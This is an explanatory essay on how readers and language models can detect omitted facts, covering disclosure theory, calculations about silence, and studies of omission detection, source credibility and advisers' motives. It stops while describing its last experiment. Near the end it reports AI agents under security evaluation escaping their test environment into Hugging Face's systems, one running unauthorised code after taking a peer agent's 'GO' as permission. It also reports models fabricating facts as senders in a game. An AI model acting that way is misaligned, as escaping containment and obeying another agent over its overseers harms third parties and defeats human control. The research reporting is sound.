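The omissions in the clinical experiment were artificial, because the researchers deleted one fact at a time from corrected notes. An author with something to hide would choose what to leave out and rewrite the text around it. Rewriting alone should not defeat the pipeline, which works from the record and does not need an awkward gap in the prose. This is an advantage over methods that look for signs of deception in the wording.

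A greater threat is that an author can choose to omit facts whose importance is debatable, since the rule responds only to facts that a model has graded critical. When Fox and colleagues extended the rule to supporting facts, it caught 59 per cent of flawed notes but also flagged 36 per cent of complete ones, because honest notes leave out many such details. The model's grades are also open to dispute. A physician reviewed ten facts that had triggered flags and at first agreed that one was critical. After seeing more context, he agreed that six were, though he considered all ten clinically important.

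Performance also changed when the team ran both versions on 261 real notes from three commercial scribes. An earlier audit had confirmed an omission in 87 of them. The pipeline flagged 52 per cent of those 87 and 22 per cent of the notes that the audit had cleared. The single prompt flagged 85 and 44 per cent of the same groups, respectively. Some of the apparent false alarms may be omissions that the audit missed, because real notes leave out more than the benchmark's corrected ones.

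After the researchers reset the single prompt's cut-off for these notes, it caught 32 per cent at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. The best of the eight ordinary judges caught 30 per cent at a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, so the advantage was much smaller than on the benchmark. A regulator would also have to set the cut-off using its own documents, including some it already knew to be complete.

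The researchers have a commercial interest in the result because they did the work at Composo, where they build evaluation tools, and designed the pipeline themselves. In a blinded comparison of ten notes on which the pipeline and an ordinary judge disagreed, the physician, lead author Sebastian Fox, sided with the pipeline every time. An outside clinician checked the grading criteria, but nobody outside the team reviewed the judges' verdicts. The team has released the benchmark and its prompts, so others can repeat the main tests.

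The evaluation may also be circular, because the pipeline lists facts from a transcript in much the same way as the researchers did when they built the answer key. They reply that a separate recipe with its own prompts ranked omission pairs about as well, so the result is unlikely to depend on one set of prompts. But that recipe also lists facts from the transcript, so it relies on the same definition of an omission as the benchmark, and no independent group of doctors has confirmed that definition.

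Other work cited by Fox and colleagues supports the central finding. In a 2026 study by DeLucia and co-authors, models judging whether medical chatbot answers were complete did little better than chance, and better prompts mainly shifted the threshold for calling an answer complete. Chen and co-authors found a similar weakness outside medicine, where a reviewing model could question only the possibilities it could name.

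Human reviewers may not share the asymmetry. In a 2025 experiment by Biro and co-authors, which Fox and colleagues also describe, physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted faults. They caught between a quarter and a third of both the omissions and the factual errors, so they found omissions no better than the two list-based methods did, but not much worse than they found errors. The result is only suggestive, because the physicians had a different task and no source document to compare the messages with. In other published studies, human detection rates run as high as 92 per cent, mostly on easier tasks.

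Listing facts from a record can reveal an omission only if the record contains the omitted fact. If the manager also keeps the test log, she can leave the two failures out of that as well. Models may not notice that the log is incomplete. Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026) found in *When Absence Is Evidence* that models often treat partial evidence as if it covered the whole question. Given a log that lists only the ten valves that passed, a model might conclude that none had failed.

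## Inferring missing context when there is no full record

An inspector who has the manager's annual report but not the test log has to work out what an informed and candid manager would have written. He can reason from the report's silence, which works even for facts that only the manager knows, but gives him a probability and no details. He can also search other people's accounts, which can recover the missing fact itself if somebody else has published it.

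### Why silence can be bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that a source's silence can reveal what it is withholding. Suppose a buyer is comparing thirteen plants, each with twelve safety valves. The number of valves that passed testing is different at each plant, ranging from zero to twelve. Every manager wants to look as good as possible and can hand over a certified test log at no cost.

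If the buyer assumes that a plant whose manager withholds the log has an average record of six passes, every manager with seven or more will produce the log. The remaining plants have between zero and six passes, so the buyer lowers the assumption to three. Managers with four, five or six passes then do better by producing their logs, and the buyer's assumption about the rest drops to one and a half. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only a manager with no passes gains nothing by producing the log.

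The argument depends on several assumptions, and each can fail:

- The source can prove any true claim. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) notes that unravelling breaks down when sources can verify only part of what they know.
- The reader knows that the source is informed. As *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) explains, a source with no evidence usually cannot prove that she has none, so one who is hiding bad news can pass for her.
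- Disclosure is free. If producing the log costs money or helps a competitor, a manager with a decent result may also stay silent.
- The reader knows which way the source would like to be misjudged, and thinks the argument through.

The last assumption often fails with people. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a simple game in which one player, the sender, could disclose or withhold private information before the other, the receiver, acted. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders withheld, unless they got repeated feedback. On average, senders accurately predicted how receivers would react, and those who withheld more did so because of their predictions.

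An inspector seldom gets that feedback because he may never learn what a silent manager knew. Investors on conference calls tend to take a refusal to answer as bad news, but they can hear that an analyst's question went unanswered, whereas nobody asked the manager to put the March tests in her annual report. A column on VoxEU concludes that policymakers should "help customers to understand the sound of silence", which raises the question of how much weight to give a particular silence.

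### Putting a number on silence

Suppose that valves fail at 20 per cent of plants. Managers mention a pass in 90 per cent of cases and a failure in 10 per cent. Out of 1,000 reports, the inspector would see this:

| | Mentioned | Not mentioned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valves passed | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Valves failed | 20 | 180 | 200 |

Of the 260 reports that do not mention the tests, 180 come from plants with a failure. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

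P(failure | silence) = (0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.18 ÷ 0.26 ≈ 69%

The manager's silence raises the probability that there was a failure from 20 to 69 per cent. That would justify asking for the log, but not accusing the manager, because nearly a third of silent managers had no failure to report.

The calculation assumes that every manager knows her plant's result. Suppose instead that she knows it with probability q, that an uninformed manager always says nothing, and that failures are equally common among the informed and the uninformed. The formula becomes:

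P(failure | silence) = (0.2 − 0.02q) ÷ (1 − 0.74q)

| Chance that the manager knows the result | Chance of failure, given silence |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69% |
| 90% | 54% |
| 75% | 42% |
| 50% | 30% |
| 0% | 20% |

A one-in-ten chance that the manager never saw the result removes about 15 percentage points. Managers therefore gain from appearing uninformed, and one who avoids reading the log to plead ignorance gains most. A signature on the log is useful to the inspector even if he can't see the results, because it moves the manager to the top row.

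Reporting habits matter just as much. If managers mention only 30 per cent of passes, because few annual reports cover valves at all, the reports from 560 of the plants that passed also omit the result. The chance that an omitted result is a failure is then 180 in 740, or 24 per cent. If last year's report had a section on valves and this year's does not, the 90 per cent figure is more plausible.

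A weak piece of evidence can suggest that the speaker had nothing stronger to offer. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (2021) describes a game in which a speaker had to show one of five sticks to someone judging whether the sticks were long or short. Weak evidence for a conclusion made some listeners believe it less, but only those who expected speakers to show their strongest evidence. An inspector who reads that "valve 3 performed well in March" might reasonably wonder how it performed in the other eleven months.

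### Language models in disclosure games

Nobody appears to have published a version of Jin and colleagues' game with language models as the receivers. The closest experiment is MixTalk, a game described in *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026). A sender knows 12 or 24 facts about a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car. The sender chooses which facts to state, and each claim slightly lowers its payoff. The receiver can check some claims, within a budget, and then estimates every fact, including the ones the sender left out. GPT-5-mini, Grok 4.1 Fast, Kimi K2 Thinking, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini each played both roles.

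The researchers measured how far receivers marked down the facts that senders had omitted:

pessimism = sum over omitted facts of weight × (expected value − receiver's estimate)

A score of zero means that, overall, the receiver treated omitted facts as average, like the buyer at the start of the unravelling argument. With 12 facts, the five models scored between 0.03 and 0.10. With 24 facts, Kimi, Gemini and GPT-4.1 mini scored between −0.02 and 0.00. Receivers had many omissions to react to, since senders left out on average 28 per cent of the facts in the 12-fact game and 59 per cent in the 24-fact game, weighted by how much each fact mattered to the sender.

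These scores make the models look credulous, but they don't prove that the models were wrong. Senders have to pay to make claims, so a sender might omit a good fact to save money. Mahmud and colleagues also do not report how low the estimates should have been.

They also reran one pairing, with Grok as sender and GPT-5-mini as receiver, under different rules. When the receiver automatically learned the truth of anything the sender disclosed, Grok largely stopped inventing facts and revealed only favourable ones. When nothing could be checked, Grok fabricated and exaggerated much more, and GPT-5-mini was most pessimistic about omitted facts. Disclosure theory suggests the reverse, because silence is most suspicious when proof is easy to give. But the researchers also made claims free in the version without checks, so cost could no longer explain a sender's silence, and the comparison can't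 settle whether the theory holds.

Omission did not lead to especially high payoffs. Gemini omitted the most as a sender and had the lowest average payoff, which Mahmud and colleagues attribute partly to the suspicion its silence aroused. Its messages also scored about 1 out of 5 for persuasiveness, while the other models scored nearly 4. GPT-4.1 mini omitted just as much in the smaller game and argued well, but earned only slightly more.

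A model can also detect a gap but misinterpret it. Mahmud and colleagues illustrate this with an insurance claim that leaves out the patient's risk factors. The screening model treats the gap as suspicious, but it associates the omission with severe illness and judges the claim too favourably.

A model can also sound trusting and still bargain hard. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, had five models haggle over groceries, with one side knowing the other's price limit. GPT-5.2 rated the uninformed side's credulity at 2.3 to 2.7 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 means weighing claims critically and 3 means tending to trust them. The informed side averaged about 1 for honesty, meaning misleading but technically true. Yet the uninformed side usually got the better price, because it opened with aggressive offers and conceded less. The experiment did not isolate the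 effect of silence, but it suggests that judging a model's scepticism by how it talks can mislead.

### Working out which missing facts matter

The inspector's other option is to find the missing facts. A half-truth gives him some idea of what to look for, because it leads the reader towards a conclusion that he can test.

*The Missing Parts* (Tang, Wang and Tung, 2025) used this idea and introduced a dataset, PolitiFact-Hidden, and a detection method, TRACER. The dataset contains 14,994 claims checked by PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation with a six-level rating scale. Tang and colleagues reduced the scale to three levels by keeping "True", merging "Mostly True" with "Half-True" because PolitiFact uses both for accurate claims that lack context, and counting everything lower as false. Each claim comes with the evidence from PolitiFact's article, but not the passage explaining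 the ruling.

In one of their examples, a politician says that unemployment has fallen to its lowest level in half a century, which shows that the government's policies are working. The unemployment figure is correct. TRACER would handle the claim in four steps:

1. It aligns the evidence with the claim. A classifier marks each sentence of evidence as presented in the claim or hidden. The unemployment rate is presented. Two hidden sentences report that most of the new jobs were part-time or gig work and that hiring was strong in hospitality and retail.
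2. It infers the intent, meaning the conclusion that the claim invites. Here that is roughly that the policies have brought broad economic success. A version of GPT-4o-mini trained for this task writes the sentence.
3. It tests what the conclusion depends on. A model lists assumptions behind the conclusion, such as that the new jobs are good ones, and judges whether the conclusion becomes less likely if an assumption is false. It then picks out the hidden sentences that support or contradict the assumptions that matter. The sentence about part-time work counts as critical, and the one about hospitality does not.
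4. It reassesses the verdict. If the critical evidence undermines the conclusion, a claim first rated true can become half-true or false.

The test set has 2,000 claims from 2020 to 2025, of which 406 are half-true. Tang and colleagues added TRACER to two existing fact-checking methods that use a language model. One, HiSS, splits a claim into smaller ones and checks each. The other asks the model to reason step by step. The table gives the results for half-true claims, with d-prime calculated from the published figures.

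| Method | Half-truths found | Flags that were right | F1 | d-prime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiSS | 37.9% | 53.7% | 44.4 | 1.1 |
| HiSS with TRACER | 66.8% | 55.3% | 60.5 | 1.5 |
| Step by step | 63.8% | 45.0% | 52.8 | 1.2 |
| Step by step with TRACER | 79.3% | 48.5% | 60.2 | 1.6 |

With HiSS, TRACER found about 117 more half-truths and wrongly flagged about 86 more claims. D-prime rose with both methods, so TRACER made the models better at distinguishing half-truths from other claims, not just more suspicious. It probably helped by giving them something specific to check.

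However, most of the other claims were plainly false, and it is harder to tell half-true claims from true ones. Only 93 test claims were true, and the F1 score for true claims rose only from 44.7 to 46.6.

Much of the benefit came from stating the intent. That alone raised HiSS's F1 score on half-truths from 44.4 to 50.9, and its macro-F1 over all three categories from 59.4 to 64.7. Adding the assumptions raised the half-truth score to 61.2 but produced so many false alarms that macro-F1 fell to 61.7. Testing which assumptions mattered raised macro-F1 to 65.7, while the half-truth score fell slightly to 60.5. The test in step three therefore mainly filters out false alarms and finds no extra half-truths.

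### A journalist has already done the search

TRACER's evidence comes from the fact-checkers' own articles. A journalist has already decided that the claim deserves scrutiny, looked for what it leaves out and written down the answer. TRACER then has to pick the important sentences from a short text that almost certainly contains them. An inspector with only the manager's report would have to do the journalist's work first.

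The labels also reflect the fact-checkers' views of what is relevant. One claim in the test set is "Under the Obama economy, utility bills are higher." Bills had risen, so HiSS rated the claim true. TRACER inferred that the speaker meant to blame Obama's policies, found that electricity rates had risen faster under Bush, and changed the verdict to half-true, which matched the label. But a reader who took the claim as a remark about household costs, rather than an accusation, could call it complete without the comparison with Bush. TRACER learned to infer intent by using examples based on PolitiFact's rulings, so its agreement with the labels partly shows that it has learned how PolitiFact reads claims.

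*RCMN* (Yi, August 2026) tested how well newer models do without the journalist's evidence, giving GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and three open models a public claim and some brief context. One message in the dataset gives accurate figures showing that poverty fell under Trump and rose under Biden, but says little about the pandemic or the temporary relief programmes that affected both numbers. The models could often tell what readers were likely to conclude from such messages, but were much worse at identifying how the messages misled, particularly when the cause was an omission. In TRACER's terms, a model can often do the second step from the claim alone, but the third requires finding more evidence.

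### Other reports as a substitute record

News coverage offers a way to find that evidence automatically, because several outlets usually report the same event and each leaves out different things. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), presented at the AAAI 2026 conference, introduces OmiGraph, a system built on this principle.

OmiGraph starts with a target post or article and searches the news of the previous three days for the most similar reports. It divides all the texts into sentences. A language model compares sentences from the target with sentences from the other reports to infer whether the target has left something out and why, for example "to downplay the political motivations behind actions". The system turns the sentences and the suspected motives into a network, and a trained classifier uses it to label the target as real news or misinformation.

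Wang and colleagues tested OmiGraph on English posts from Twitter and fact-checking sites and on Chinese posts from Weibo. Adding OmiGraph to a classifier based on BERT, an older language model, raised macro-F1 from 0.71 to 0.75 in English and from 0.79 to 0.84 in Chinese. The largest reported gain, from 0.56 to 0.73, came from adding it to a language model that had only a prompt. Most of that gain probably came from training on labelled examples, since the BERT classifier reached 0.71 with training but no information about omissions.

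Another of their tests casts doubt on how much the other reports contribute. The researchers replaced the real articles with a language model's suggestions of what the target might have left out. With guidance on common types of omission, this version scored 0.742 in English, against 0.753 with real articles and 0.711 for BERT alone. About three-quarters of the improvement therefore did not require real articles. The model may have enough general knowledge to infer what is missing, or its comments may help the classifier recognise dubious posts for some other reason.

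*Latent Causal Void* (Li, Jian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to rely more on the missing fact itself. The system retrieves three articles from the previous seven days and has Llama 3.1 8B compare each with every sentence of the target. The model writes a short phrase naming a fact that the article contains and the sentence lacks, or reports that nothing is missing. In the paper's example, a post describes a violent crackdown on unarmed protesters, while other reports add that only two officers were on duty and that the crowd had tried to storm government buildings.

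The system scored 0.786 in English and 0.887 in Chinese, 2.6 and 2.8 points above the best published results for OmiGraph. Replacing the phrases with generic links between the same texts lowered the scores by about three points, so the content of the phrases seems to help. Removing the other articles lowered them by more than four points.

The margin over OmiGraph is less certain than it looks. Li, Jian and colleagues copied OmiGraph's results from the earlier paper, and some of the English figures are inconsistent. OmiGraph's macro-F1 is given as 0.761, but its F1 scores for the two classes average 0.756. The newer system's accuracy is given as 0.808, which is higher than both of its class F1 scores (0.793 and 0.780). This is impossible with only two classes.

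A larger problem is that neither system's score measures how well it detects omissions. The labels mark whether a post is misinformation, so a system gets full credit for flagging an invented story that omits nothing of interest. The English posts are also very short, averaging about 1.4 sentences, and almost any news article will contain facts that such a post lacks. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a post says that Chicago has an official policy of "protecting criminal aliens who prey on their residents". OmiGraph correctly identifies an omission, the city's plan to sue the Trump administration over its threat to cut funding, but the post's main fault is its hostile description of the policy. Neither evaluation scored whether the systems named the right missing facts or motives.

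### When every source has the same gap

Other reports can replace a missing record only if their writers had independent access to the facts. The United Nations cap on sulphur in shipping fuel was public when Macquarie Infrastructure left it out of its offering documents, so a search for news about heavy fuel oil could have found it. But nobody outside the plant knows about the two failed valves. If five local papers covered the plant's safety record, they may all have relied on the manager's press release, and a system that compares their articles would find that they agree. Min and colleagues found that models tend to treat partial evidence as complete, and five matching articles could reinforce that tendency.

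*NewsLens* (2026) describes a system that looks for facts missing from both progressive and conservative accounts of an event. For a set of articles on Kashmir, its lists of missing facts repeatedly included independent checks on the casualty figures and the prospects for a long-term diplomatic settlement. The test was small and used articles the researchers had collected by hand. An investigator can use such a list to decide what to ask, but can't get the casualty figures from it.

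Retrieval can also bring in true but irrelevant facts. *MisleadQA* (2026) took questions that six models could answer correctly unaided and added a true statement that did not apply to the case. In an average of 29 per cent of cases, the models then switched to the wrong answer that the statement suggested. The rate was 16 to 26 per cent for five of the models and 73 per cent for OLMo-2-13B. An inspector's model that retrieves an accurate story about failed valves at a sister plant might similarly treat it as evidence against the wrong manager.

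Even with good sources, a system has to separate misleading omissions from ordinary ones. Wang and colleagues used a model to sort the omissions in 500 English and 500 Chinese items, and found them in real news as well as in misinformation. Misinformation more often left out comparative figures and other people's viewpoints, while real news more often simplified complex issues. These are differences in frequency across groups, so a missing comparison is weak evidence against any single article.

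Looking harder for omissions can make the sorting worse. *What's Left Unsaid?* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell when a headline and picture gave a misleading impression of a news story. The models had the full article, so their task was easier than the inspector's. The test also included only cases on which two other models agreed. The table compares two sizes of the Qwen3-VL model with versions that reason at length before answering. The d-prime values come from the published rates.

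| Model | Misleading previews flagged | Fair previews flagged | d-prime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 42% | 5% | 1.4 |
| 8B, with reasoning | 71% | 32% | 1.0 |
| 235B | 76% | 4% | 2.5 |
| 235B, with reasoning | 76% | 19% | 1.6 |

With reasoning, the smaller model caught more misleading previews, but its false alarms rose so much that it became worse at telling misleading previews from the others. The larger model only produced more false alarms. Li, Wu and colleagues found that the reasoning models often treated minor, harmless differences between preview and article as signs of deception. Extended reasoning doesn't always have this effect, since it helped the judge of clinical notes in Fox and colleagues' experiment. But a headline has to leave out nearly everything in the article, so a model that searches it for omissions will always find some.

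## Weighing who is speaking and why

When nobody can supply a missing fact, a reader still has to decide how far to believe the source who may have left it out. That depends partly on whether the source knows the facts and partly on whether they want the reader to know them. Psychologists call the habit of weighing both competence and motive "epistemic vigilance". One part of it, motivational vigilance, is adjusting how far to believe a source based on their intentions and incentives.

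A source who knows more may also have more reason to mislead. The plant's receptionist has no reason to mislead the inspector about the valves, but she has never seen a test log. The manager has read the log and could lose her bonus if the inspector reads it too. Only someone who knows about the two failures can deliberately omit them, so a reader who trusts people simply because they are well informed is most vulnerable to the people best able to mislead him. The earlier calculation about the manager's silence assumed both that she knew the result and that she preferred not to report a failure.

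### Rating news outlets

Most research on how language models judge sources concerns news outlets, because professional raters have already scored them. In *Decoding AI Judgment*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) gave three models (Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 405B) text from the home pages of 2,302 English-language news sites and asked whether each site was reliable, without defining reliability. They compared the answers with ratings by NewsGuard, a company whose staff assess matters such as editorial standards, corrections and transparency.

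The models recognised 85 to 97 per cent of the sites that NewsGuard considered unreliable. They did less well on reliable sites, and GPT-4o mini called a third of them unreliable. A second service, Media Bias/Fact Check, had also rated 977 of the sites, and the models agreed with more than 90 per cent of its "high" and "low" credibility ratings. In its middle category, GPT-4o mini called 75 per cent of sites unreliable, Llama 66 per cent and Gemini about half.

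The models also listed words to explain their verdicts. They often gave phrases such as "neutral tone" and "local news" for reliable sites, and "sensationalism" and "conspiracy" for unreliable ones. The words they picked out from unreliable home pages included "trump", "biden" and "deep state". All three models misjudged reliable right-leaning sites more often than reliable centrist or left-leaning ones. A model's stated reasons may not match what produced its verdict, but a home page rarely shows how an outlet handles corrections, so the models must have relied on something other than NewsGuard's criteria. *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025), the final version of the research, covers six models and suggests that they may match experts through word associations rather than by applying the experts' standards.

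Such features of a text are called credibility signals, and *A Survey on Automatic Credibility Assessment Using Textual Credibility Signals* (2024) reviews 175 papers on them. These signals are of little use against a careful author. The manager's annual report has a neutral tone and no conspiracy theories, and it would look just as credible if it mentioned the valve failures.

More specific questions seem to help. In *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs*, Mujahid, Azizov and colleagues (2025) wrote prompts based on professional fact-checkers' criteria and combined the answers to predict the ratings of whole outlets, doing considerably better than earlier methods. But models do not apply every criterion equally well. *Evaluation of reliability criteria for news publishers with large language models* (Pratelli, Bianchi and colleagues, 2025) compared a model with three experts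 on 352 articles. Agreement was good on three of six criteria, including whether an article attacked a person or organisation, and only fair on sensational language and bias.

A model's ratings can also match those of professional raters without being accurate. In *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, Yang and Menczer (2023) found that nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta could rate most of the outlets tested, but someone still has to decide which ratings are right. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026), which examines how models that read images treat news brands, describes Media Bias/Fact Check as contested and centred on the English-speaking world. An outlet's rating is weak evidence of whether one of its articles leaves something out.

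### When two sources disagree

A rating matters only if it changes what a model concludes. To test this, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, took descriptions of fictional people, buildings, events and other subjects from an existing dataset. They altered one detail at a time, such as a person's date of birth, to produce pairs of conflicting but equally plausible versions. Thirteen open-weight models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, had to choose between the versions. The researchers measured how far the choice moved when they named a fictional source for each one:

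source preference = P(version A | sources named) − P(version A | no sources named)

Suppose a model gives version A a probability of 50 per cent when neither version has a source, and 70 per cent when A comes from a government office and B from a private person. Its preference for the government office is 20 percentage points. Across 7,440 conflicting pairs, the models overall ranked government first, then newspapers, then private people and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. All 13 favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers, while an academic title made only a slight difference.

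Repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse these preferences. Extra training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79 per cent and kept at least 72.5 per cent of the original preferences. Without such training, a model might give the manager's figure more weight because five departments had copied it from her report.

Schuster and colleagues also asked the models directly which source was more credible. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the models stated the same preference they had shown in their choices, but more strongly. In 38, they stated the opposite preference. An inspector therefore can't reliably predict whose account a model will accept by asking it which source is more credible.

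Features other than reliability also affect which sources models favour. Earlier research cited by Schuster and colleagues found that models favour passages more relevant to the question. In *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026), models followed the more recent evidence more consistently than explicit information about which source was reliable. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) found that models' preference for a source sometimes completely overrode the content, and that simple instructions often failed to prevent this. It is less clear whether polished writing outweighs reliability. Schuster and colleagues excluded style from their test by putting every claim in an identical table.

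None of these experiments isolates motive. A government registry differs from a private person in what it knows, how carefully it checks and what it stands to gain, so a model's general preference for institutions could reflect any or all of these differences. That preference would be a poor guide to an inspection report written by an institution with something to hide.

### A rational model of advice

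Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, tested motive directly. They needed a standard for how much a listener should discount interested advice, and used a mathematical model that Kerem Oktar, who also worked on these experiments, had developed with two co-authors. It begins with the speaker, who cares partly about the listener and partly about himself:

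R_joint(a) = λ × R_L(a) + (1 − λ) × R_S(a)

Here *a* is something the listener might do, such as buying a product. R_L is the listener's benefit from doing it and R_S is the speaker's. The speaker's benevolence, λ, runs from 0 for someone purely selfish to 1 for someone purely altruistic. The speaker tends to choose words that lead to a high joint reward:

P_S(u) ∝ exp(β × Σ R_joint(a) × π_L(a | u))

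The sum covers all the listener's possible actions. The term π_L(a | u) is the probability that a listener who takes the words *u* at face value responds with action *a*. The parameter β measures how consistently the speaker picks the most rewarding words. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to".

A vigilant listener then reasons backwards from what she has heard:

P_L(R_L | u) ∝ P_S(u | R_S, R_L, λ) × P(R_S) × P(R_L) × P(λ)

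For each possible quality of the product, the listener estimates how likely this speaker would be to recommend it. If she is unsure how benevolent he is or how he is rewarded, she averages over the possibilities.

Suppose the plant manager has to replace the two failed valves, and a contractor can either recommend a brand or say nothing. A good valve is worth 1 to her and a bad one −1, and she considers both equally likely. She would buy the valve if he recommended it and not otherwise. With β set at 2, the formulas give these chances that a recommended valve is good:

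| | No commission | Commission worth 3 to him |
|---|---|---|
| He cares mostly about her (λ = 0.9) | 86% | 80% |
| He cares mostly about himself (λ = 0.2) | 60% | 50% |

With the commission, the selfish contractor would recommend the valve about 99 per cent of the time whether it was good or bad, so she learns essentially nothing about it from his advice. The commission hardly affects the value of the benevolent contractor's advice.

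The calculation assumes competence, because the contractor knows whether the valve is good. Wu and colleagues say a complete test of vigilance would have to combine motive with competence.

### Advice and spied answers

Their first experiment adapted a game that Watson and Morgan devised for people. A player looks at a picture of blue and yellow circles and works out how many more are blue. A partner then tries a harder picture with the same answer, makes a guess, and may revise it after seeing a number from the first player. That number is either advice the first player chose to give or the first player's actual answer, which the partner has "spied".

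GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each played both roles. Like people, both models moved their guesses significantly less towards advice than towards spied answers. They also moved their guesses further when the players shared the reward than when the players competed for it. People moved about 34 per cent of the way towards advice and 37 per cent towards spied answers. When the models reasoned step by step before revising, they moved more than 60 per cent of the way in three of four cases, so reasoning made them follow both kinds of information more closely.

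The instructions stated that a spied answer was always the first player's real guess and that advice did not have to be honest. The experiment therefore shows that these models can act on a warning about motive, but not that they would question a speaker's motives without that warning.

### Sixteen speakers

In their next experiment, Wu and colleagues had models judge recommendations in finance, real estate and medicine. In the finance setting, a romantic partner, a close friend, a neighbour or a stranger recommended a credit card and received a referral bonus of $0, $10, $100 or $1,000. A model rated the offer for each of the 16 combinations of speaker and bonus. In separate conversations, it rated how much each speaker cared about the listener and how much each bonus would matter to the speaker.

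The researchers put those last two sets of ratings into the rational model, which predicted how good the offer should seem in each case. They then calculated the correlation between these predictions and the language model's own ratings of the offer. A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. The table gives averages over all settings and prompts, and its last column shows the correlation between each language model's ratings and people's.

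| Model | With the rational model | With people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.29 | 0.27 |

The large models without extended reasoning did best. DeepSeek-R1's average was low, but its results differed sharply by role. Its correlation was 0.79 when it received the recommendation itself and −0.14 when it was helping a user who had received one. An inspector who asks a model about the manager's report puts it in the helping role. However, all three reasoning models are now old, and Wu and colleagues ran them only 10 times per condition, compared with at least 40 for most of the others.

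This set-up also made motives hard to miss. Each prompt stated the bonus outright, and each model rated all 16 speakers in one conversation, where only the speaker and the money changed.

### Three hundred sponsorships

Real persuasion is rarely labelled so clearly. For their last experiment, Wu and colleagues took 300 random sponsored segments from YouTube videos, in which the presenter promotes a product for money. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B the transcript, with product and brand names removed, along with the video's title and the channel's name and description. In separate conversations, each model rated the product's quality, how much the deal benefited the channel, and how far the channel could be trusted to care about its viewers.

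Each model received four prompts, which varied whether it answered immediately or reasoned first, and whether it judged for itself or on behalf of a user. The 12 correlations with the rational model ranged from −0.01 to 0.19. Nine of them were below about 0.11, and with 300 items, correlations that small could easily be chance.

The researchers then added a sentence asking the model to consider why the channel was recommending the product, "specifically paying attention to their intentions and incentives". All 12 correlations rose, eight of them significantly. The highest, for GPT-4o answering immediately on behalf of a user, rose from −0.01 to 0.31. Prompts based on Grice's ideas about conversation, or on bias in general, were less effective.

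Longer transcripts were associated with lower correlations. With the added sentence in place, the researchers compared the shortest quarter of the transcripts with the longest. The correlation was higher for the short transcripts in ten of 12 comparisons and effectively zero for both groups in the other two. For GPT-4o answering immediately for itself, the correlation fell from 0.39 to zero. Each quarter contains only 75 transcripts, so any single difference could be due to chance, but the consistent direction suggests that models account for motive less well as other material accumulates. That would be a problem in an inspection, where the manager's report may run to dozens of pages.

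### What a low correlation means

These correlations measure whether a model's opinion of the product follows from its own opinions of the presenter and the deal. Wu and colleagues describe the analysis as a check of internal consistency. Nobody tested the products, so the correlations do not measure whether a model was right about them.

A model could therefore score well and still be too trusting. If it treated every presenter as highly trustworthy but rated products slightly lower when the presenter seemed a little less so, its correlation could be close to 1. Correlation also doesn't depend on the overall level of the ratings, so a model could overrate all 300 products by the same amount without lowering its score.

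A model could also score badly for good reasons. Suppose it distrusts a channel but rates the product highly because it reads in the transcript that an independent laboratory tested it. Most people would call that judgement sensible, but the rating departs from the prediction. Wu and colleagues raise a similar possibility, that models were responding to signs of competence, which the rational model leaves out.

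Some of the fall in correlation from 0.9 to below 0.2 probably comes from the design. The credit card speakers ranged from a lover with nothing to gain to a stranger with $1,000 at stake, whereas every YouTube presenter was a paid promoter. Correlations tend to shrink when the things being compared vary less. The models also rated each sponsorship without another speaker for comparison.

The improvement from the added sentence is similarly hard to interpret. The sentence directs a model to consider intentions and incentives, and the score rewards ratings that depend on them. The model evidently followed the instruction, but its ratings may not have become more accurate. Even so, a model whose distrust affects its ratings only after a reminder is a weak defence against a source with a motive to mislead.

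### Agents with a bad adviser

Later experiments measured how models respond to bad advice. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) was prompted by an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI models undergoing a security evaluation broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One agent had reasoned that it should not attack the company. But after another agent wrote "GO" on a shared message board, the first agent concluded that "the GO authorization arrived" and ran unauthorised code. It had treated a peer's message as permission from someone with the authority to give it.

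The researchers built three kinds of task from real scams, malware and software flaws. An agent had to find a safe download among dangerous websites, choose the best of several second-hand listings, or pick the one code change that fixed a security hole. GPT-5, which had the right answer, advised the agent honestly in some runs. In others, it steered the agent away from the best choice or towards the worst. The agents were Grok 4.5, GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Opus 4.8.

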